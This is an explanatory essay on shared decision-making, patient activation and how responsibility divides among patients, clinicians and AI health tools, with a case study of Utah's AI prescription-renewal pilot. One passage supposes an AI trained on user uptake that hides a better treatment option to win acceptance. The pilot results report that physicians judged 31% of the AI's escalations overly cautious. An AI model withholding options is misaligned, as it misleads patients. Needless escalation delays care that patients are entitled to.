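# Shared decision-making, patient activation and collaborative care as models for AI health tools

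## Three clinical models of shared responsibility, and where AI tools enter

Shared decision-making, patient activation and collaborative care are three medical approaches to dividing responsibility between patients and clinicians. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient exchange information, weigh the options together and agree on what to do. Patient activation is a person's knowledge, skill and confidence in managing their own health and care. Collaborative care is team care in which a care manager, often a nurse, tracks the progress of a list of patients and changes treatment with a doctor and a specialist. All three predate software that can answer medical questions, read a person's health records or adjust a dose. Such software now does some of the work that patients and clinicians do under these approaches, so anyone who designs or evaluates it has to decide again how to divide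 that work.

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to the hormone insulin and too much sugar stays in the blood. A 58-year-old woman with the condition might see a clinician four times a year for twenty minutes each time, or eighty minutes in total. During these visits, they decide which drugs she takes and what blood sugar level to aim for. The rest is up to her, including what she eats, whether she walks after dinner, whether she takes her evening tablet, and what she does about a high reading when her next appointment is seven weeks away. Clinicians call this daily work self-management, and it makes up most of diabetes treatment.

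### Who decides: the paternalistic, informed and shared models

For decades, doctors chose treatments and patients went along. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, name several forces that changed this: consumerism, the women's movement, patients' rights laws, and studies of regional variation in medical practice. The studies undermined doctors' authority to decide alone by showing that similar patients got different treatments depending on where they lived and which doctor they saw, so the doctor's choice could hardly be the one correct medical answer.

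Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan, researchers at McMaster University in Canada, set out to say what should replace it. People were already recommending shared decision-making, but loosely, and a doctor could claim to practise it on the strength of a friendly manner. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, proposed four conditions for a decision to count as shared:

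1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both share information.
3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

The conditions exclude much conscientious medicine. A doctor who explains every option and then leaves the patient to choose has not met the third condition, and one who asks what the patient wants, thinks it over and announces a prescription has not met the fourth.

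Two years later, in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1999), the same researchers split the decision into steps and compared three models at each step. The table combines their comparison with a similar one in *Clinical decision-making*, a study of physicians' preferences that calls the informed model "consumerism".

| Step | Paternalistic model | Informed model | Shared model |
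|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Doctor to patient, the minimum that consent requires | Doctor to patient, everything medical that the choice requires | Both ways: medical facts from the doctor, values and circumstances from the patient |
| Weighing the options | Doctor, alone or with other doctors | Patient, with anyone else the patient brings in | Doctor and patient together |
| Deciding | Doctor | Patient | Doctor and patient |

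Suppose the woman's tablets no longer keep her blood sugar down. She could add a weekly injection that often leads to weight loss but also to nausea, a different daily tablet, or insulin, which can push blood sugar dangerously low. Under the paternalistic model, the doctor picks one, assuming that a good doctor can find the best treatment without learning much about her life. Under the informed model, the doctor explains the benefits and risks of each option without recommending one. Charles and colleagues quote the physician David Eddy, who defended this view: "Ideally, you and I are not even in the picture." On Eddy's account, two patients with the same facts can choose differently and both be right.

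Under the shared model, the patient mentions that she drives a bus and fears a sudden drop in blood sugar at the wheel more than nausea. The doctor says which drug he leans towards and why. Both have a legitimate stake in the outcome, and they work towards a choice that both can accept. Her decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values.

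Charles and colleagues thought partnership mattered most in serious illness, where several treatments exist and their outcomes are uncertain. For a rash with a simple, effective treatment, they saw no pressing need to ask how the patient would like to decide. Seriously ill patients often feel vulnerable and may not raise the subject, so Charles and colleagues made opening the conversation the doctor's job. They also expected real consultations to mix the models and to change course midway. For example, a patient may learn enough during a visit to take over the decision, which turns a shared process into an informed one. Asking only at the start how involved someone wants to be is therefore not enough, which is a problem for software that records a preference at sign-up and acts on it for a year.

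### Decisions that come back

The original model was based on potentially life-threatening illness, in which a few large decisions come at key points. In *A shared treatment decision‐making approach between patients with chronic conditions*, Montori, Gafni and Charles (2006), two of whom were among the model's three creators, asked whether it also applied to diabetes and found it incomplete.

A decision about cancer surgery is often urgent, requires little of the patient to carry out, and can't be undone afterwards. A decision about a diabetes drug can usually wait a few weeks, and the patient and clinician can revisit and reverse it without losing much. The patient also has to carry it out every day, mostly alone. Montori and colleagues therefore put more weight on patient and clinician as partners in difficult choices, and added an ongoing partnership between the patient and the whole clinical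 team, which the 1997 model lacked.

Suppose the woman and her doctor choose the injection in a conversation that meets all four conditions. In the third week the nausea gets bad and she stops. She has now made a second treatment decision by herself, with no exchange of information and no agreement, and the clinic will hear of it in two months if she brings it up. Nobody has behaved badly, but the 1997 conditions describe the conversation in which they chose the injection and don't cover the weeks after it. Reversibility also helps her, though. When a wrong choice does little harm, she and the clinician can try a treatment, look at the readings and change their minds, and she (or a tool) can make small changes without a meeting.

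What patients and clinicians each know also changes over time. *Making Diabetes Care Fit* describes shared decision-making in diabetes as patients and clinicians working together to make a care plan that responds to the patient's problem, that she can manage with the time and energy she has, and that suits her goals and values. Over the years, patients become the experts on what they can manage in their own lives, so a division of labour that suited a patient in the month of diagnosis may fit badly five years later.

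In *Shared decision-making in primary care*, Murray, Charles and Gafni (2006) argued that doctors and patients in general practice should also share the choice of what to discuss in a given visit. They added, sixteen years before ChatGPT appeared, that doctors may not be patients' only, or even main, source of technical information.

### Ability to act, and keeping track

Even if the drug was well chosen, its benefit still depends on whether the woman can inject herself, recognise a side effect and tell an ordinary bad day from a warning sign. Patient activation concerns these abilities. Researchers usually assess it with the Patient Activation Measure (PAM), a questionnaire that scores people from 0 to 100 and sorts them into four levels. Activation differs from willingness, because she may want full control of her treatment but lack the skill for it, or have the skill and prefer that someone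 else take charge.

It also depends on whether anyone notices when things go wrong. In ordinary practice, a patient who misses an appointment is often overlooked because the clinic responds to the people who turn up. In collaborative care, a care manager works from a list of everyone under treatment, contacts those who have lost touch or aren't improving, and brings the hard cases to a doctor and a specialist so that treatment changes. Researchers have tested collaborative care in many randomised trials, especially for depression.

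Both ideas have a place in the Chronic Care Model, which the physician Edward Wagner and colleagues in Seattle developed in the 1990s. Wagner's starting point was that clinics had organised themselves around acute illness, with short visits prompted by symptoms, and that people with long-term conditions did badly as a result. The model lists six things to change:

- the organisation and leadership of the health system
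- links to resources in the community
- support for self-management
- the design of care delivery, including who on the team does what
- decision support, such as guidelines and access to specialists
- clinical information systems, including registers of patients

Together these should produce productive interactions between an informed, activated patient and a prepared team that acts before problems arise. Self-management support is meant to build the patient's activation. Collaborative care organizes the team's side, with the care manager under delivery design, the specialist under decision support, and the list of patients under information systems. Shared decision-making is one form the interaction between patient and team can take.

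Shared decision-making concerns how to choose a treatment, activation concerns how able the patient is to act on that choice, and collaborative care concerns who keeps track of what happens next. Success at one does not bring success at the others. The woman may choose a drug carefully but be too afraid of the needle to take it. A skilled and confident patient can spend years on a drug that nobody asked her about, and a care manager can follow up faithfully on a plan the patient never wanted.

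Evidence from type 2 diabetes loosely fits this separation. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes*, a review, cites one study in which shared decision-making was associated with higher activation, which was in turn associated with better medication adherence, lower cholesterol and lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. But the review also cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found little evidence of a link between shared decision-making and either adherence or blood sugar control. A well-made choice may improve health only when the patient's ability and the clinic's follow-up are also in place, though studies that measured sharing badly could produce the same result. Either way, developers have little reason to expect that an excellent tool for comparing treatments will lower blood sugar by itself.

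### AI health tools in late 2026

Here, "AI health tool" means any AI system that advises, monitors or coaches patients, whether the patient chose it or a clinic supplied it. The most useful distinctions among these tools are who introduced them and what they are allowed to do.

Consumer assistants are the most visible. In July 2026 OpenAI opened a feature that lets adult users in the United States connect ChatGPT to their medical records and to Apple Health, which collects data from phones and wearables. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the assistant can compare a new lab result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, and help a user consider the options a doctor has discussed. One sample screen shows it recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner to someone who has missed a workout. In the terms of Charles and colleagues,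 the assistant takes part in exchanging information and weighing the options. When it recommends the walk, it moves into self-management. By default it asks permission before using connected data, and OpenAI presents it as supporting professional care, not replacing it. The records can also be out of date. OpenAI warns that they may still list a drug after the user has stopped taking it, which is the change the woman's clinic missed.

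Other tools come from the clinic. A health system may give patients a program that asks about symptoms between visits, collects readings from a home meter and passes worrying answers to a nurse. Passing a problem to someone with more authority or skill is called escalation. Here, unlike with most consumer assistants, someone has agreed to receive the problem. Other products are for clinic staff. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026), for instance, announces agents that operate healthcare software on behalf of care teams. Patients may never see such a system, though it can shape what they hear from the clinic.

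A smaller group of tools changes treatment directly. The established example is automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first such system for adults with type 2 diabetes. These pumps run on specialised control algorithms and have little in common with a chatbot, but they are a practical example of delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act within stated limits without asking each time.

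Any of these tools may also track one person's goals, history and care across many sessions, which makes it a longitudinal health agent. Researchers proposed a design framework for such agents in 2026.

Usage figures are good for chatbots and poor for everything else. OpenAI puts the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week, up from 230 million in January, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* (2026) reported. Surveys of American adults give similar pictures with different questions:

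- In late 2025 one in four reported having used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health (2026), which ran the survey with Gallup.
- In a poll from June 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% turned to chatbots for health at least monthly.
- The same month 34% told the Pew Research Center that they ever did so for at least one of eight reasons, as Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

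YouGov found that only 8% of Americans go to AI first for health guidance, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% who start with a professional.

According to Pew, a quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the overall figures probably overstate use among people with type 2 diabetes, who tend to be older. The age gap may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports some of the biggest increases among adults 45 and over.

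People can want information from AI without wanting it to make decisions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults in the same June survey said they were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Most accept AI for particular jobs if a human reviews the result. Even for a routine task like handling prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults are open to AI, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes.

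Human review, however, requires a clinician to be involved. More than half of the recent users in the West Health survey consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, which is consistent with using it alongside a clinician's care. A separate March poll by KFF (2026) found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a professional. Roughly four in ten did not, so their use of AI did not meet the first of the 1997 conditions, that a physician take part.

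## Which decisions belong to the patient, the clinician or the AI tool, and who answers for them

A treatment has to be broken into separate decisions before a patient, a clinician and an AI tool can divide responsibility for it. When a bus driver's tablets no longer control her diabetes, for example, settling on her next drug involves at least two decisions: which drugs are medically reasonable for her, and which of those she will take. Selecting the options calls mostly for medical knowledge, while choosing among them depends more on what she values and can live with. Cave (2019), in *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, describes how English law gives the selection to clinicians and the choice to patients, and how the two overlap in practice.

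### Bolam, Montgomery and McCulloch

In *Bolam* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". Under this professional practice test, two competent doctors can treat the same patient differently without either being negligent. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that courts could reject expert opinion that did not stand up to logic, but the profession still set the standard.

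For a long time, courts usually excused a doctor who kept quiet about a risk if enough other doctors would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which Tan describes in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* as a famous break with earlier law. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which raised the risk of a difficult birth, and the court held that her doctor should have told her about the option of a caesarean. Doctors now have to disclose material risks and any reasonable alternative treatments. Under the test restated in *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (Modern Law Review, 2024), a risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor should realise that it would matter to this particular patient.

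*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, a Scottish case, settled who decides which alternative treatments are reasonable. Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in March 2012 with chest pain, nausea and vomiting. The cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, found no clear case of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. When she last saw him, he told her he had no chest pain. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen or mention it as an option. He went home on 6 April and died after a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that if she had told him about the drug, he would have taken it and lived. Experts testified that some doctors would have prescribed it, but that a responsible body of medical opinion supported her approach.

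The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the family. Its summary, *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023), gives the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor considers reasonable. She isn't negligent for leaving out the other six if responsible medical opinion supports ruling them out. She must tell the patient about all four reasonable treatments, including the three she doesn't recommend, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable, and explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' briefing, gives as the judgment's first consequence that a doctor can't simply describe the option he or she prefers.

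The judges worried that a wider duty would oblige doctors to describe treatments they thought inappropriate, bombard patients with information and leave doctors unsure what the law required. These are good reasons, but they don't resolve a problem Cave had raised four years earlier, that a patient's values can matter before the list of options is complete. In Cave's example, a less effective treatment would save an opera singer's voice. A doctor who ranks treatments by effectiveness alone would leave it out, so the singer couldn't choose it. Similarly, a doctor who ranks diabetes drugs by how far they lower blood sugar might leave out a weaker one that rarely lowers it too far, even though a bus driver might care most about avoiding that. According to Cave, under UK professional guidance doctors should already consider the patient's views when they identify options. In these examples, that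 means asking about the patient's job before drawing up the list.

AI tools affect both the selection and the choice. A chatbot will list all ten treatments, so the woman may arrive asking why nobody mentioned the seventh. Software may also narrow the list for the clinician. *McCulloch* protects a doctor's clinical judgement when responsible medical opinion supports it, but a model's shortlist is not in itself clinical judgement or responsible medical opinion. A doctor who adopted one without thinking would presumably still have to show that responsible doctors could have ruled out the same treatments.

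### Why a patient can refuse any treatment but not demand one

In *Re J*, an English case about whether to ventilate a baby with severe brain damage, Lord Donaldson described how doctors on one side and parents or a court on the other limit each other (quoted in Birchley, *Deciding Together?*, 2013). Doctors can recommend treatment A over B, and can decline to give treatment C. Parents or the court can refuse A, B or both, but "cannot insist on treatment C".

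The same structure holds for adults, but they have a stronger right to refuse. An adult may refuse any treatment, even one that would save her life, as long as she has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the decision at hand. But in *Burke* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that autonomy does not entitle a patient to insist on a particular treatment regardless of its nature.

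If a patient refuses an injection, others only have to leave her body alone, but if she demands one, a clinician has to prescribe it and answer for the result. Cave lists other reasons to let clinicians decline. Patients would have less reason to trust doctors' judgement if doctors supplied whatever patients asked for. Unjustified treatment can harm patients and use up resources, and staff suffer when they have to give care they believe is wrong. Doctors still may not refuse on a whim, because withholding an option that any responsible doctor would have offered can be negligent.

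Chatbots will make it more common for patients to demand a particular treatment. *Premature consent and patient duties* (Rebera and Dimitriou, 2021) discusses patients who settle on a treatment before seeing a professional, base the decision on an unreliable source, and hold to it after hearing better information. The philosopher J.K. Davis, who named this "premature consent", had argued that such patients are incompetent and misinformed. Rebera and Dimitriou disagree, because a competent person can misjudge one source or be stubborn. They think the patient is at fault for not taking part in good faith, which requires being willing to justify or revise her starting assumptions.

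Their account fits a patient who brings in a dubious web page better than one whose chatbot has read her medical records and is often right. Because the chatbot may be reliable, good faith requires more of her doctor. He can still decline to prescribe, but he should answer her argument first.

### Can two people share a decision if only one can consent?

Between "the doctor decides" and "the patient decides" there is a range of arrangements. The Swedish ethicists Lars Sandman and Christian Munthe set out nine in 2010, all of them versions of shared decision-making. Cave concentrates on the four in which doctor and patient discuss and evaluate the options together and do more than swap information:

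- **Patient choice:** they reason together, and the patient has the final say.
- **Paternalism:** they reason together, and the doctor has the final say, though treatment still needs the patient's authorisation.
- **Joint decision:** they reason on more equal terms and try to reach a conclusion that belongs to both.
- **Professionally driven best-interest compromise:** they fail to agree, and the doctor accepts an option that he considers second best because the patient will stick to it.

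Suppose the doctor thinks the woman needs insulin and she hates the idea. They might reach a joint decision by talking until both believe the same drug is right for her. Or they might compromise, with the doctor still thinking insulin is better but prescribing a tablet because he expects a weaker drug she takes to help more than a stronger one she doesn't. The compromise has to stay within professional limits, so he can't agree to something he believes will harm her.

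One objection to calling a decision "joint" is that only the patient can consent to treatment of her body. The decision would then be hers alone, and the word "joint" would be only a courtesy.

The objection confuses consent with agreement about what to do. Treatment needs an offer from the doctor, which the patient can't compel, and permission from the patient, which the doctor can't give for her. Doctor and patient can still share the reasoning that leads to these two acts and the belief that the chosen drug is a good one. Charles and colleagues required agreement of this kind.

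But the objection does succeed when patient and clinician disagree. Sandman and Munthe's joint decision doesn't settle what happens if discussion fails, so either one party decides or they fall back on the compromise. Under English law, the patient has the final say on refusing treatment and the doctor on offering it. Joint decision is still a good aim for a conversation, but because it doesn't resolve deadlocks, anyone building an AI tool into the process also has to write down a rule for them.

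Engelsma (2023), in *Sharing a medical decision*, makes it possible to see this with numbers. Engelsma argues that decisions can be more or less shared, depending on how each party ranks and scores the chosen option, how similar those rankings and scores are, and how much each gives up. Suppose doctor and patient score three drugs out of five:

| Drug | Doctor's score | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|
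| Weekly injection | 5 | 3 |
| Daily tablet | 3 | 5 |
| Insulin | 2 | 1 |

The scores add up to eight whether they choose the tablet or the injection, but the doctor gives up two points if they choose the tablet, and the patient gives them up if they choose the injection. Both decisions are equally shared on all six of Engelsma's considerations because the measure treats both parties alike. But the patient will live with the drug and can refuse the injection, while the doctor considers both drugs reasonable and has no good reason to withhold the tablet. A measure of agreement therefore can't replace a rule about whose preference prevails. Engelsma also accepts that a highly shared decision may be morally wrong, and Birchley similarly argues that when children are in intensive care, agreement between parents and doctors doesn't guarantee that a decision is right for the child.

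The compromise raises a different worry because the doctor is steering the decision and may try to persuade the patient. Her consent to the tablet means little if she doesn't know that he thinks insulin would work better. *Montgomery* requires him to tell her about insulin as a reasonable alternative, so he should be open that the tablet is a compromise. An AI tool could easily fail to do this if its developer trains it on which advice users follow, because it may learn to recommend whatever she is likely to accept without mentioning the better option.

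Cave follows the legal distinction, using paternalism with discussion for deciding which options to offer and patient choice for choosing among them. Cave reserves the compromise for disputes about people who lack capacity, but it also seems useful for a patient who has capacity and a long-term condition, because the result depends so much on whether she keeps taking the drug.

### Dividing five diabetes decisions

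Most decisions in diabetes are smaller than choosing a drug. It helps to split each one into four roles: proposing a course of action, deciding on it, carrying it out and being told about it. Without an AI tool, a reasonable allocation of these roles for the woman would be as follows.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar target | Clinician, after asking about her job and past lows | Patient and clinician together | Patient, day by day | The rest of the clinic team |
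| Choice of drug | Clinician, who selects the reasonable options and recommends one | Patient, among those options | Clinician prescribes, patient takes it | Pharmacist and clinic team |
| Dose step | Clinician, or patient using a rule agreed earlier | Patient and clinician together, or patient alone within the rule | Patient | Clinic, at the next contact |
| Response to a low reading | Clinician, in a plan written beforehand | Patient, at the time | Patient, or whoever is with her | Clinic, if the low was severe or keeps happening |
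| Sharing of data | Clinic asks for her readings | Patient | Patient brings her meter or diary | The people she has agreed to |

The blood sugar target is a joint decision because it involves medical and personal questions almost equally. Tighter control protects her eyes and kidneys over the years, but with some drugs it also causes more lows, and if she has one while driving she could lose her job or kill someone. In an emergency she has to take sugar immediately, so she and her clinician have to discuss what to do in advance.

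Now add an AI tool that receives readings from a glucose sensor and can message both her and the clinic.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar target | Clinician; the tool may point out that the target no longer fits her readings | Patient and clinician together | Patient, with reminders from the tool | Both, before the tool starts using a new target |
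| Choice of drug | Clinician; the tool may suggest options for the clinician to check | Patient, among options the clinician has confirmed | Clinician prescribes, patient takes it | Clinician, about any drug advice the tool gave her |
| Dose step | Tool, within limits the clinician has set | Patient confirms each step, unless she and the clinician agreed to automatic changes | Patient, or the tool if it controls a pump | Clinician after each change, and at once when the tool reaches a limit |
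| Response to a low reading | Tool, with an immediate alert that repeats the agreed plan | Patient; if she doesn't respond, the plan applies | Patient; the tool pauses a pump or calls her chosen contact | Contact and clinic, on terms she accepted beforehand |
| Sharing of data | Tool's operator asks separately for each purpose | Patient | Tool sends the data | Patient, through a log of who received what |

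The "decides" column hardly changes, even though an automated insulin pump makes choices that no person reviews. The patient and the clinician have made the decision that matters, which is to delegate authority to the device, and either can end the arrangement. How well delegation works depends on its limits and the means of stopping it. A tool that could set its own limits would need an entry in the "decides" column, which neither the shared model nor the law provides for.

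The larger difference is that the clinic now learns of each dose change. Before the tool arrived, the clinic learned little, and late, and nobody could blame it for missing a reading in a paper diary. Once the tool reports each change, the clinic has information it might have acted on and can no longer say in its defence that it wasn't told. Clinics should decide who reads the messages, and how soon, before the tool sends any.

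If she uses a consumer chatbot that her clinic doesn't know about, the second table doesn't apply, because no clinician has confirmed the options or set the limits. If she changes her dose on the chatbot's advice, she has made that decision alone.

### Who answers when the tool proposes or acts

When a clinician acts on a tool's proposal, existing negligence law covers the case fairly well. The clinician answers for the decision as for any other, and courts will ask what a competent professional would have done with the same advice. But in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, three of 20 professionals worried about their legal position if they went against an AI recommendation. One general practitioner would feel comfortable only if the technology company took liability for errors. Two others expected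 the tools to help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the tool advises the patient directly. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a test in which someone asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. The chatbot reported no interaction, although the combination is dangerous. In US law, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, known as a learned intermediary. A doctor still fills that role when AI supports a clinician, but there may be no intermediary when AI advises the patient directly.

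Etkin and Joralemon think a more urgent consequence is that, under ordinary malpractice law, clinicians may come to have a duty to ask patients whether AI has given them prescribing advice. The woman's doctor would have to add one question to the usual "what else are you taking?", and would take on some responsibility for a consumer product the doctor never chose. Asking takes little time and could prevent serious harm, but no clinician could correct everything a chatbot has told a patient in a twenty-minute appointment.

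An injured patient can also sue the maker of a defective product under product liability law, often without having to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

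Medical device regulators act earlier, by deciding what a company may sell. Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if it serves health professionals and lets them check the basis of each recommendation. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption and relaxed its approach to software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software that recommends treatment to patients falls outside the exemption, though the agency may choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk products. The same dose advice can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the software gives it to the doctor or to the woman.

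EU device law has no equivalent exemption for software that a clinician can check. Software that informs treatment decisions is generally a device that needs review by an outside body. An AI device that needs such review is normally "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties such as human oversight. Those duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Device law and liability law apply in the meantime.

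### Utah's prescription renewals

The clearest test of these questions is in Utah, which has let a company's AI renew prescriptions. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can try AI under supervision. In January 2026 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, the AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression.

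A patient confirms her identity on a website. A chatbot then asks about her prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It must also screen for side effects, interactions and allergies, and ask whether the drug still works. It may then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must escalate to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. The company excluded all injectable drugs, so in Utah the woman might renew her diabetes tablets this way but not her weekly injection.

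The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three they check a random sample. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the published results come from a system in which a physician makes the final decision on each renewal the AI proposes.

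Those results cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information in the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97%, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Of the escalations, they judged 31% overly cautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

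- about 65 recommended renewals that the first physician would not approve without more information
- about 22 that neither physician found appropriate on the information available
- about 87 escalations that a physician thought unnecessary

Utah welcomes the caution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit either.

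These figures are encouraging but have a serious weakness, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the physician would have missed it too and agreed with the AI. Agreement measures whether the AI draws the same conclusion from its notes as a doctor would, but it is little evidence that the notes are complete. The state has since started an independent evaluation. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot, and its slides for the board list improved requirements on records and continuity of care.

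Later phases will also protect patients differently. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, a looser check than the state describes. At that rate, reviewers would see about two of the 22 doubtful renewals in every 1,000 requests. Checking a sample shows how often the system goes wrong, but it doesn't protect patients whose cases aren't checked.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the agreement. They objected to its premise as well as its safeguards, arguing that a renewal requires reassessment, including whether to adjust the dose. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every case. Both sides have a point. For a patient who is stable on her tablets, a renewal mostly carries out a decision that someone has already made.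 But continuing a drug is also a decision, and a patient who can renew without seeing anyone may never hear that a better option has appeared. The rule that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals is therefore as important as any of the chatbot's questions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Anyone harmed keeps their usual legal remedies, including the right to sue, and Doctronic covers the state's losses from claims. In return, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agrees not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against a company that keeps to the contract, which removes one of the ordinary ways of holding a prescriber to account.

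It is also unclear who would be liable if a patient sued. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor would, mostly because no one has brought them such a case. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, and the state's slides mention changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability. In phase one, an injured patient could at least point to the physician who approved the renewal, but from phase two on, some renewals will reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen them.

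A state can't waive federal law. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot can therefore continue without a decision on whether the system is a medical device.

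In the autumn, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults, a pilot described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review those for the next 500 after they are issued. To advance a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI can match patients to treatments only from a list of pathways approved in advance.

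## Finding out how much responsibility a patient can and wants to take

Leaving each dose step to a patient makes sense only if she can judge it and wants to. Researchers use the Patient Activation Measure (PAM) to ask about ability, and the Control Preferences Scale to ask how much of a decision a patient wants to make herself. Both questionnaires are short enough for an app to give to millions of people, so designers need to know how far to trust one person's answers.

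### How Hibbard's team built the PAM

Judith Hibbard and colleagues at the University of Oregon published the PAM in 2004. They asked a panel of experts what a person has to know, believe and be able to do to manage a chronic disease, and discussed the same topics with 19 patients in two groups. The experts and patients mostly agreed, though patients gave less weight to emotional support from family and friends. The researchers then assembled 80 questions, dropped five after trial interviews, and tested the rest on 100 people. They used a revised version with 22 statements in a telephone survey of 1,515 Americans aged 45 and over. In 2005 they cut it to the 13 statements that most studies now use.

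To select and order the statements, they used a Rasch model, which places people and statements on one scale. In its simplest form, for a statement that people can only accept or reject, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = person's activation − statement's difficulty

P is the probability that the person agrees. When activation equals difficulty, P is one half, and it rises as activation exceeds difficulty. Someone who agrees with a hard statement has therefore usually agreed with the easier ones too. (The PAM offers four degrees of agreement, so it needs an extended version of the formula.)

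The easiest of the 13 statements to agree with, at 38.6 on the 100-point scale, is that patients are ultimately responsible for managing their own condition. Knowing what each prescribed drug does is at 42.5, and understanding the causes of the condition is at 47.0. The hardest, at 53.0, is being confident of keeping up diet and exercise in stressful times. Hibbard's team interpreted this order as a path that patients follow, from belief to knowledge, then action, then persistence. Because the order came from asking different people once, it shows which statements are harder to accept but not whether each patient progresses in that sequence.

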